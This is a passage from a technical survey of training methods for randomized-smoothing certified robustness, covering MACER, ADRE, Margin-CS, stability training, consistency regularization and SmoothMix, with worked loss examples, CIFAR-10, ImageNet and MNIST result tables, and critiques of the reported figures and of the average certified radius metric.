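For $\sigma=1.0$ on CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues add the radius term only after the learning rate has dropped. They also found training more stable when they sharpened the softmax only in the radius term, and the example below does the same.

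With $\gamma=8$, the threshold is a radius of $4\sigma$, just above the sampling ceiling of $3.8\sigma$, so there is no single target radius. At $\sigma=0.25$ and $\lambda=12$, the hinge satisfies $\lambda\ge 1/s$ for every target up to 0.92.

Here is one pass at those settings, with two classes and four noisy copies to keep it short.

1. The network scores the four copies. The true class leads by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first three and trails by 0.1 on the fourth.
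2. The ordinary softmax gives the true class 0.574, 0.550, 0.525 and 0.475. The average is 0.531, and the cross-entropy term is $-\log 0.531=0.63$.
3. The sharpened softmax gives 0.992, 0.961, 0.832 and 0.168. The average is 0.738, close to the actual vote of three in four.
4. The true class has the larger average, so the radius term is on. The soft radius is $0.25\times\Phi^{-1}(0.738)=0.16$.
5. The threshold is $4\sigma=1$, so the radius term is $12\times(1-0.16)=10.1$, and the total loss is 10.7.

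Suppose the weight update moves the fourth copy from trailing by 0.1 to leading by 0.1. The soft radius doubles to 0.33 and the radius term falls by 2.0, while the cross-entropy falls by only 0.02. If all four leads were reversed, the image would be misclassified, the radius term would be zero, and only a cross-entropy of 0.76 would remain. In this example, training therefore puts far more emphasis on an image that is already classified correctly than on one that is misclassified.

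The loss also jumps up when an image crosses the decision boundary to the correct side, because a barely misclassified image has no radius term and a barely correct one has a radius term of 12. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, since the indicator has no gradient, but it makes the training loss a poor measure of progress.

### Certified accuracy

Salman and colleagues had released hundreds of SmoothAdv networks. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues used the one with the highest ACR at each noise level. Certified accuracies are in percent.

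| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Method | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| | | MACER | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 |
| | 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 0.709 |
| | | MACER | 66 | 53 | 38 | 19 | 0.726 |
| | 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 45 | 38 | 32 | 25 | 0.787 |
| | | MACER | 45 | 38 | 32 | 25 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0.528 |
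| | | MACER | 68 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| | 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0.815 |
| | | MACER | 64 | 53 | 43 | 31 | 0.831 |
| | 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 1.003 |
| | | MACER | 48 | 43 | 36 | 30 | 1.008 |

MACER has higher certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at small radii but lower at large ones. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, MACER's clean accuracy is 16 points higher, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 10 points lower. At $\sigma=1.0$ on ImageNet, MACER certifies 14% of images at radius 3.0, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. Their ACRs differ by only 0.005 to 0.018.

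The gains over Gaussian training are much larger, but at low noise the radius term explains only part of them. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, Gaussian training has an ACR of 0.416. Setting $\lambda=0$, which keeps the 16 copies but drops the radius term, gives 0.488, about half of the improvement to 0.556 achieved with the radius term. The radius term matters far more at $\sigma=0.5$, where the ACR is 0.491 for Gaussian training, 0.515 with $\lambda=0$ and 0.726 with $\lambda=4$. At this noise level, the smaller $\lambda=2$ looks like the best tradeoff. Compared with $\lambda=0$, it raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21% to 36%, while clean accuracy stays at about 70%.

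The radius term needs several copies of each image. With $\lambda=12$ at $\sigma=0.5$, the ACR is 0.712 with 16 copies, 0.589 with two and 0.306 with one, which is well below the ACR from Gaussian training. With a single copy, the term can only increase the network's confidence on copies it already classifies correctly, and does nothing to correct the misclassified ones.

### Training time

Zhai and colleagues timed all three methods at $\sigma=0.25$, using one NVIDIA P100 card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

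| Dataset | Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 |
| | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 |
| | MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 | 0.470 |
| | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 | 0.528 |
| | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 | 0.544 |

The claim of 39% less training time on ImageNet comes from the last two rows. It holds for this pair of networks, but the saving depends on how much computation the SmoothAdv setting needs. The ImageNet baseline at $\sigma=0.25$ uses two attack steps and one noise draw, which takes three passes through the network per image. The baselines at $\sigma=0.5$ and 1.0 use one attack step and need two passes. Scaling the measured SmoothAdv time by two thirds gives about 129 hours, which would reduce MACER's saving to 8%.

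On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv probably trains faster than MACER at $\sigma=0.5$. Both SmoothAdv networks used ten steps, but the one at $\sigma=0.25$ used eight draws and the one at $\sigma=0.5$ used two, so the second needed a quarter of the passes. It should take about 21 hours to train, a third of MACER's 61.6. Zhai and colleagues list 82.92 hours for both networks, so they seem to have reused the $\sigma=0.25$ figure for $\sigma=0.5$.

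*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) states that MACER raises the ACR by 10–20% and takes more than ten times as long to train. The first figure fits ImageNet and the second fits CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, MACER raises the ACR by 15% to 17% over Gaussian training but takes only 2.2 times as long. On CIFAR-10, it takes 47 times as long, and the reported gain is 34% or more.

### Lower figures in later comparisons

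Zhai and colleagues reported ACRs of 0.556, 0.726 and 0.792 for MACER on CIFAR-10 at the three noise levels. Sun and colleagues later listed lower values of 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760, which put MACER behind SmoothAdv at every noise level. They used the original networks where these were available and otherwise retrained with the original settings, but they do not explain the lower values.

Shorter training may explain some of the difference, but not all of it. Zhai and colleagues also ran MACER for 150 epochs instead of 440. At $\sigma=0.25$ they got 0.531, almost exactly the later figure, but at $\sigma=0.5$ they got 0.712, well above the later 0.680.

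Luck and selection may account for some of the rest. When Zhai and colleagues varied $\gamma$ at $\sigma=0.5$, the ACR fell from 0.712 at $\gamma=12$ to 0.634 at 14, then rose to 0.695 at 16. A smooth effect of $\gamma$ would not produce this dip, so single runs probably differ by several hundredths, and reporting the best settings favors lucky runs. Vaishnavi and colleagues also fell short of the original result on ImageNet, with 0.653 at $\sigma=0.5$ against 0.831. The cause is unknown, but two independent groups got worse results with MACER than its inventors did, and its lead over SmoothAdv looks doubtful.

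### How ACR became the standard score

The average certified radius (ACR) gives a single ranking of MACER and SmoothAdv even though their certified accuracy curves cross. MACER's radius term is close to a differentiable version of ACR. Its hinge threshold lies just above the largest radius that sampling can certify, so almost any increase in a correctly classified image's radius lowers the loss in proportion.

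The average certified radius (ACR) can rise even when certified accuracy falls at most of the radii many users care about. On MNIST at $\sigma=1.0$, MACER certified fewer images than Gaussian training at every listed radius up to 1.0, and its clean accuracy was 89%, compared with 95% for Gaussian training. Its ACR was still higher, 1.520 against 1.417, because it certified 28% of images at radius 2.25, while Gaussian training certified only 10%.

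Sun and colleagues trace the use of ACR for evaluation back to 2020 and surveyed later papers at four leading machine learning conferences up to 2024. They counted 13 papers that kept Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure and proposed general-purpose methods. Ten of these customized the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on ACR even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

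### ADRE: penalizing the strongest wrong class

Feng, Wu and colleagues proposed the other 2020 method, ADRE ("adaptive radius enhancing"), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*. They first tried the most direct approach, subtracting a multiple of the radius from the Gaussian training loss for every image, whether or not the network classified it correctly. Training was unstable and could settle on bad solutions. Their explanation is that the radius does not depend on the label, so a network that is confidently wrong can still reach a low loss. MACER avoids this by switching off the radius term for misclassified images.

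ADRE avoids it by replacing the radius with a term that depends on the label:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[-\log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big]+\lambda\,\log\max_{c\ne y_i}\bar F_c(x_i)\Big).$$

The second term penalizes the average probability of the strongest wrong class. Lowering that probability enlarges the radius when the prediction is right, because the class is the runner-up, and shrinks the radius of the mistake when the prediction is wrong, because the class is the winner. No inverse normal CDF appears, so no cutoff is needed.

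The term also applies to misclassified images but has little effect on them. Suppose there are two classes and the true class has probability $p$ on every copy. The loss then pushes up the true class's lead in raw score with strength $(1-p)+\lambda p$, where $1-p$ comes from the cross-entropy and $\lambda p$ from the new term. With $\lambda=0.1$, these are 0.9 and 0.01 at $p=0.1$, and 0.01 and 0.099 at $p=0.99$. Without a hinge, the push never falls to zero and the loss has no minimum, which may be why Feng and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.3 or less.

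On CIFAR-10 they changed only the added term, so the comparison with Gaussian training isolates the term's effect. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23% to 30%, and clean accuracy from 65% to 67%. MACER reported 38% certified accuracy at the same radius. At $\sigma=1.0$ the term made almost no difference.

On ImageNet, ADRE with the better of its two values of $\lambda$ comes within two percentage points of MACER's reported accuracy at every radius that both papers list, for all three noise levels. ADRE used one noisy copy per image and 50 epochs, while MACER used two copies and 120 epochs, so ADRE made about a fifth as many passes through the network. ADRE also used a newer training recipe, with label smoothing and a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of this result. The baseline figures match those of Cohen and colleagues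 to the percentage point, which suggests Feng and colleagues did not retrain the baseline with the newer recipe.

They also combined the term with SmoothAdv, in both the attack and the weight update, and reported further gains. Because ADRE lowers the runner-up's share, they proposed a certificate, T-Certify, that bounds this share separately instead of assuming it is as large as possible. T-Certify certified more images at every radius, most noticeably at large $\sigma$. It tries several ways of dividing the allowed error between the two bounds and keeps the largest radius. Because it chooses after seeing the votes, the probability of a wrong certificate could be nearly 0.2%, not the stated 0.1%.

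### When some mistakes cost more than others

A single radius treats all wrong classes alike, but labeling a malignant tumor benign is worse than the reverse. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted MACER's loss to this situation. The user supplies a cost for each pair of true and predicted classes. For a wrong class $j$ that carries a cost, the pairwise radius is

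$$R_j=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_j)\Big],$$

and no perturbation shorter than $R_j$ can turn a correct prediction into class $j$. A groupwise radius does the same for a set of costly classes, using the largest share among them. Suppose a cat has 60% of the vote, dog 30% and truck 2%. The general radius is $0.39\sigma$, but the radius against truck is $1.15\sigma$. If only trucks matter, the guarantee is three times as large with no retraining.

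For training, Xin and colleagues compute these radii from averaged softmax outputs and apply a hinge loss to them, with separate thresholds for ordinary and costly inputs. The loss weights each costly mistake in proportion to its cost. They tested the method, Margin-CS, on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ and compared it with simple reweighting, which gives images from the sensitive class more weight in an existing loss. The entries are the percentages of test images from one sensitive class that each network certified against the costly mistakes at radii above 0.5.

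| Training | Every mistake is costly | One specific mistake is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| MACER | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Gaussian, reweighted | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Margin-CS | 54.8 | 92.4 |

All of these networks had an overall accuracy between 64% and 68%. When every mistake on the class matters, reweighting achieves nearly all of the gain, and Margin-CS adds about a point to the best reweighted baseline. Margin-CS has a clear advantage when only one kind of mistake matters, because it can then enlarge the radius against that wrong class alone.

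Xin and colleagues also trained on HAM10k, a collection of skin-lesion images, and weighted a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With only two classes, the cost-sensitive radius equals the general one, so any benefit must come from training. Margin-CS detected 41% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25% for MACER and 15% for Gaussian training. All three had an overall accuracy of about 83%.

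## 2020: penalizing predictions that change with the noise

The certified radius is larger when the base classifier gives the same label to more of an input's noisy copies. Gaussian training, SmoothAdv and MACER increase this agreement indirectly, by raising the probability that the network gives to the true class. Stability training and consistency regularization instead add a term to the loss that penalizes changes in the network's output under noise.

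### Stability training

Penalizing predictions that change with noise is an older idea than randomized smoothing. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) used it in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* to make networks tolerate small image distortions. Their network underfit when they trained it on noisy images, so they applied the ordinary loss to clean images and used noisy copies only to penalize changes in the output.

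Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, brought this to smoothing. They had proved a certified radius larger than PixelDP's, though smaller than the one Cohen and colleagues later found, and it grew with the gap between the two largest vote shares. More stable predictions under noise would widen that gap. For an image $x$ with label $y$, their loss is

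$$-\log F_y(x)\;+\;\gamma\Big(-\sum_c F_c(x)\,\log F_c(x+\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is the cross-entropy between the clean and noisy predictions. The label enters only through the clean image, so the network learns to classify noisy copies by imitating its own clean predictions.

Li and colleagues state that stability training generally works better than Gaussian training. Their evidence is a comparison with a network "without stability training". That network would have been easy to beat if it was trained without noise, and the main text does not specify whether its training included any.

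*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) compared stability training directly with Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10, with the best of five weights, stability training had ACRs of 0.421, 0.521 and 0.526 at the three usual noise levels, slightly below the 0.424, 0.525 and 0.542 of Gaussian training. On MNIST, stability training was slightly better at every level. Jeong and Shin's explanation for the lower CIFAR-10 scores is that the network has to do well on both clean and noisy images. Fitting the clean images, they argue, uses up capacity for little benefit, because the network hardly ever receives anything like a clean image during smoothing.

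Other groups had more success. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, certified robustness in L1 distance and found that stability training with a weight of $\gamma=6$ tended to beat the other three methods they tried, including adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues had used the same weight, and their stability-trained network, without extra images, certified 58.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.435 and $\sigma=0.25$, compared with about 47% for Gaussian training, interpolated from Cohen and colleagues' figures. Differences in architecture and training may explain some of the gap. But Jeong and Shin's networks failed completely at weights of 5 and above, so the method seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

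### Average confidence and vote share

Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of an image. It classifies every copy correctly, so $p_A=1$ and certification returns the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Network B gives the true class a probability of 1.0 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so its $p_A$ is 0.6 and its radius is only $0.25\sigma$.

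Both networks have an average probability of 0.6, so their soft smoothed classifiers are identical. An objective that uses this average, such as the one in SmoothAdv's attack, has the same value for both. MACER's sharpened softmax largely separates them. At its usual setting of $\beta=16$, it turns A's 0.6 into 0.998 and leaves B's outputs at 1 and 0, which gives soft radii of about $3.0\sigma$ for A and $0.25\sigma$ for B.

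Jeong and Shin objected to averaging softmax outputs because it steers training towards confidence near 1, which a large radius does not require. They wanted a loss that would not penalize a network like A.

### The consistency loss

Let $\bar F(x)$ be the average of the network's softmax outputs over the noise. Jeong and Shin add two terms to the Gaussian training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big]+\eta\,H\big(\bar F(x)\big).$$

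The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_c P_c\log(P_c/Q_c)$, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Here it penalizes differences between each noisy prediction and the average. The entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_c P_c\log P_c$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Without the entropy term, a network could reduce the divergence by giving every class nearly equal probability.

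Each training step uses two noisy copies per image ($m=2$) and averages their outputs to estimate $\bar F$. With one copy, the average would equal the single prediction, so the divergence would always be zero. Jeong and Shin fix $\eta$ at 0.5 in most experiments and tune only $\lambda$.

The divergence term is closely related to the gap in Jensen's inequality that Gaussian training already penalizes. Expanding it gives

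$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big)=\sum_c \bar F_c\Big(\log\bar F_c-\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\log F_c(x+\varepsilon)\Big).$$

The bracket is the Jensen gap for class $c$, the amount by which variation under noise raises the average log loss. The Gaussian training loss includes this gap for the true class. Consistency regularization adds $\lambda$ times the weighted average of the gap over all classes.

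Gaussian training can favor a confident network over a more consistent one with a larger radius, and the added weight can reverse this preference. With $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, the table compares network A with a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the rest.

| | 0.6 on every copy | 0.99 on 95%, 0.1 on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | $3.8\sigma$ | $1.6\sigma$ |
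| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.145 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Total loss | 0.85 | 1.68 |

Network A has the lower full loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.3. Estimating the terms from two copies lowers the second network's expected loss to 1.15, which is still above A's.

An earlier version of the method penalized the cross-entropy between the average and each noisy prediction, which equals the divergence plus the entropy, so both terms had the same weight. Giving each term its own weight made little difference on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. With $\lambda=10$, the ACR was 0.725 for an entropy weight of 10 and 0.720 for a weight of 0.5.

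### What perfect consistency guarantees

Like Zhai and colleagues, Jeong and Shin split the error at a target radius $r$ into wrong predictions and correct predictions whose radius is too small. They leave the wrong predictions to the cross-entropy. For the rest, they use the bound

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(x)=y,\;R<r\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}\big(p_A<\Phi(r/\sigma)\big),$$

where the probabilities are over images. If the network's output is the same on every noisy copy, $p_A$ is 1 for every image and the right-hand side is zero. Perfect consistency is therefore sufficient to eliminate this part of the error.

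The argument does not involve the label, so it doesn't show that the predictions are correct. A network that classifies every image as a cat makes predictions that never change with the noise. Jeong and Shin's failed stability-training runs are examples. At $\sigma=0.5$ and weights of 5 or more, the network certified 10.8% of CIFAR-10 images at every listed radius up to 1.75. Its ACR of 0.206 is 10.8% of the maximum radius, so its votes were essentially unanimous on the images it classified correctly.

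Near-perfect consistency is not sufficient either. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on half of the noisy copies and 0.49 on the other half, the divergence is only 0.0002, but the vote is tied and the radius is zero. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, made the related point that networks with different cross-entropies can have the same vote share. Jeong and Shin note that whatever minimizes their penalty also minimizes disagreement in the vote, but real training stops short of that minimum. The cross-entropy and entropy terms have to move the predictions away from the decision boundary.

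### Certified accuracy

The CIFAR-10 results below are in percent, except for ACR. SmoothAdv is the best network that Salman and colleagues released for each noise level.

| $\sigma$ | Training | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| | Consistency, $\lambda=20$ | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.552 |
| | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
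| | MACER | 79.5 | 55.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0.525 |
| | Consistency, $\lambda=10$ | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.720 |
| | SmoothAdv | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 0 | 0.717 |
| | MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 0.542 |
| | Consistency, $\lambda=10$ | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.756 |
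| | SmoothAdv | 45.6 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 0.785 |
| | MACER | 41.4 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 23.4 | 17.4 | 0.744 |

At $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by about a point compared with Gaussian training and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14 points. Consistency regularization and SmoothAdv have practically equal ACRs at that noise level, but consistency regularization has 11 points more clean accuracy and 6 points less certified accuracy at radius 1.5. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that these were single runs. Jeong and Shin repeated the MNIST experiments five times and found standard deviations in ACR of at most 0.007. They did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiments, where an ACR lead of 0.003 means little.

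These figures also explain much of the drop in MACER's results in later comparisons. Jeong and Shin certified the released MACER networks on all 10,000 test images and got lower ACRs than Zhai and colleagues had reported. They traced the difference to the original code, which by default tests only 500 consecutive images. Zhai and colleagues' figures for SmoothAdv are within 0.01 of those in the table, so the smaller sample seems to have raised only MACER's ACR.

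On ImageNet, consistency regularization matches SmoothAdv at $\sigma=0.5$ but not at $\sigma=1.0$.

| $\sigma$ | Training | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0.733 |
| | Consistency, $\lambda=5$ | 55 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0.822 |
| | SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0.825 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 0.875 |
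| | Consistency, $\lambda=5$ | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 17 | 0.982 |
| | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 1.040 |

Jeong and Shin describe this as one fixed configuration, but they lowered $\eta$ to 0.1 at $\sigma=1.0$.

The penalty also works with SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$, adding the penalty with $\lambda=1$ raised the ACR from 0.785 to 0.816, the highest in the paper. Clean accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.7%, and certified accuracy was lower at every listed radius up to 1.0. The gain came from larger radii, such as 2.25, where certified accuracy rose from 14.9% to 17.3%.

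### Training cost

Jeong and Shin timed each method on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ with one NVIDIA TITAN X card.

| Training | Settings to tune | Peak memory (GB) | Hours | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 2.9 | 4.6 | 0.525 |
| Consistency | 2 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 0.720 |
| SmoothAdv | 4 | 3.0 | 23.1 | 0.717 |
| MACER | 4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 0.691 |

Using two copies of each image roughly doubles the time of Gaussian training. SmoothAdv took 2.7 times as long as consistency regularization, although with ten attack steps and two draws it needs eleven times as many passes through the network. Each method ran in its own official code, and differences in the code's efficiency may explain why the gap in time is smaller. MACER's 14.1 hours may be too low for the network in the table. At the speed Zhai and colleagues measured on a different card, 14.1 hours would cover only about 100 of the 440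 epochs they used for their main results.

The larger saving in compute may come from tuning, because Salman and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find the best settings for SmoothAdv. Because the loss takes little compute, it is also convenient for other purposes, such as training a predictor that chooses a noise level for each input. On two smaller architectures, ResNet-20 and DenseNet-40, Jeong and Shin kept $\lambda=10$ and got ACRs of 0.686 and 0.661. SmoothAdv scored slightly higher with its default settings, at 0.692 and 0.671, but slightly lower with the settings tuned for ResNet-110.

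### Sensitivity to the weight

The supplement to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports a test of $\lambda$ on MNIST at $\sigma=1.0$, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.5.

| $\lambda$ | $r=0$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 1.619 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 4.2 | 1.714 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 5.4 | 1.740 |
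| 10 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 5.9 | 1.735 |
| 20 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 6.7 | 1.720 |
| 25 | 73.2 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 6.5 | 1.226 |
| 30 | 44.9 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 10.6 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 0.456 |

Between 1 and 20, the ACR barely changes and clean accuracy declines slowly. Above 20, the network collapses towards giving every image the same label, so its votes are nearly unanimous and its accuracy is close to chance. Jeong and Shin call this a desirable property for a term that trades accuracy for robustness, but a network trained above 20 would be of little use to most users.

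The entropy term seems to contribute to the collapse. With the divergence alone at $\lambda=50$, clean accuracy was still 93.4% and the ACR 1.707. A network that gives every image the same confident label has no divergence and almost no entropy, so both penalties are near their minimum. Stability training may have failed at weights of 5 and above because its cross-entropy also contains an entropy term, weighted by $\gamma$. Entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier version of consistency regularization trained normally on CIFAR-10 with both weights at 20.

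The exact form of the penalty matters less than having one. Gaussian training gave an ACR of 1.620. With a penalty at $\lambda=5$, the ACR was 1.732 using a squared difference between the two noisy predictions, 1.729 using the divergence alone and 1.740 using the full loss. Increasing the number of noisy copies from two to eight raised the ACR only slightly, from 1.740 to 1.762, and took about four times the computation.

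## 2021 to 2023: treating confident and unconfident inputs differently

Consistency regularization applies the same penalty to every image, although some images are unlikely to get 99% of the vote under heavy noise. MACER had already switched off its radius term for misclassified images. SmoothMix and CAT-RS go further and adjust the training objective for each image according to how confident the network is about it.

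Confidence here means the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to a class. For the winning class, this share is $p_A$, which determines the certified radius. Confidence has no such link to robustness in an ordinary network, which can be 99% confident about an image yet change its prediction after a tiny perturbation. With smoothing, a few forward passes on noisy copies give a rough estimate of a prediction's robustness, which would otherwise require an attack or a proof.

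### Confident mistakes near an image

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at $\sigma=0.5$ and recorded the votes at the points the attack found. The entries are average vote shares in percent.

| Largest distance allowed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 66.4 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Strongest wrong class | 24.2 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

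At a distance of 5, the classifier is more confident in a wrong class than it was in the right class on the original images. In one of the paper's examples, the attack made the image resemble another class. In another, it only removed the features of the original class, which gives no reason for high confidence in any class. Jeong and colleagues hypothesize that such over-confident points reduce the certified radius of the nearby original image.

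The geometry supports this only at short distances. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the radii at the image and the wrong-class point can add up to at most the distance between the two points. An 82% share certifies a radius of 0.46, so at a distance of 5 the radius at the original image can be as large as 4.5. Even with a wrong-class radius of 1.9, the most that sampling can certify at this noise level, it can be 3.1. Distant mistakes therefore do not force the radius to be small, and the main evidence for the method is its results.

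### Mixing an image with its adversarial point

SmoothMix searches for an adversarial point $\tilde x$ with the same objective as SmoothAdv. Unlike SmoothAdv, it does not pull the point back when the point moves too far from the image, but $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ can still move it at most $\alpha T$. On CIFAR-10, this limit is $8\sigma$, or 4 at $\sigma=0.5$, where SmoothAdv typically uses an attack radius of 1 or 2.

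The training image is then a blend of the original and the adversarial point, with a soft label (a set of class probabilities instead of a single class):

$$x^{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,x + w\,\tilde x, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\bar F(x) + w\cdot\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{U}\big[0,\tfrac12\big].$$

Here $\bar F(x)$ is the network's average softmax output over the noise, $C$ is the number of classes, and the last term of the label gives every class the same probability. The ratio $w$ stops at one half because some adversarial points still look like the original class, and giving those points a uniform label could harm the classifier.

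One image goes through training as follows:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors and a mixing ratio $w$, and set $\tilde x = x$.
2. Move $\tilde x$ by $T$ gradient steps of length $\alpha$ that lower the true class's average probability over the $m$ noisy copies.
3. Form $x^{\text{mix}}$ and $y^{\text{mix}}$.
4. Add the same $m$ noise vectors to $x$ and to $x^{\text{mix}}$, compute the cross-entropy of each against its own label, and update the weights on

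$$L = L^{\text{nat}} + \eta\,L^{\text{mix}},$$

where $L^{\text{nat}}$ is the Gaussian training loss on the original image, $L^{\text{mix}}$ is the loss on the blend, and $\eta$ is 5 on CIFAR-10.

Suppose the network gives the true class an average probability of 0.8 among ten classes, and the attack ends at a distance of 4. With $w=0.3$, the blend lies 1.2 from the original, and its target for the true class is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59$. The target is less confident than the prediction at $x$, but the true class still comes first by a wide margin. Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change their order. If the network matched this target on every noisy copy of the blend, the true class would win all the votes.

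Although the stated aim is to reduce confidence, the loss also pushes the decision boundary away from the image, up to half the search distance, or $4\sigma$. The strength of this push depends on the image. If the network is undecided at $x$, the target is nearly uniform along the whole line, so training toward it encourages almost no robustness.

SmoothMix has an optional one-step adversary, which replaces the original image in the loss with the first point of the search. This adds a weak form of SmoothAdv without extra computation.

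### What SmoothMix gains

Jeong and colleagues reported these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| $\sigma$ | Training | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 57.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.553 |
| | with one-step adversary | 74.2 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0.525 |
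| | SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 0.715 |
| | with one-step adversary | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0.737 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 0.542 |
| | SmoothMix | 47.1 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 0.725 |
| | with one-step adversary | 45.1 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 0.773 |

Without the one-step adversary, SmoothMix keeps nearly all of the baseline's clean accuracy. At the two higher noise levels, adding it lowers clean accuracy by two or three points and raises certified accuracy at radii of 1.0 and beyond by about as much.

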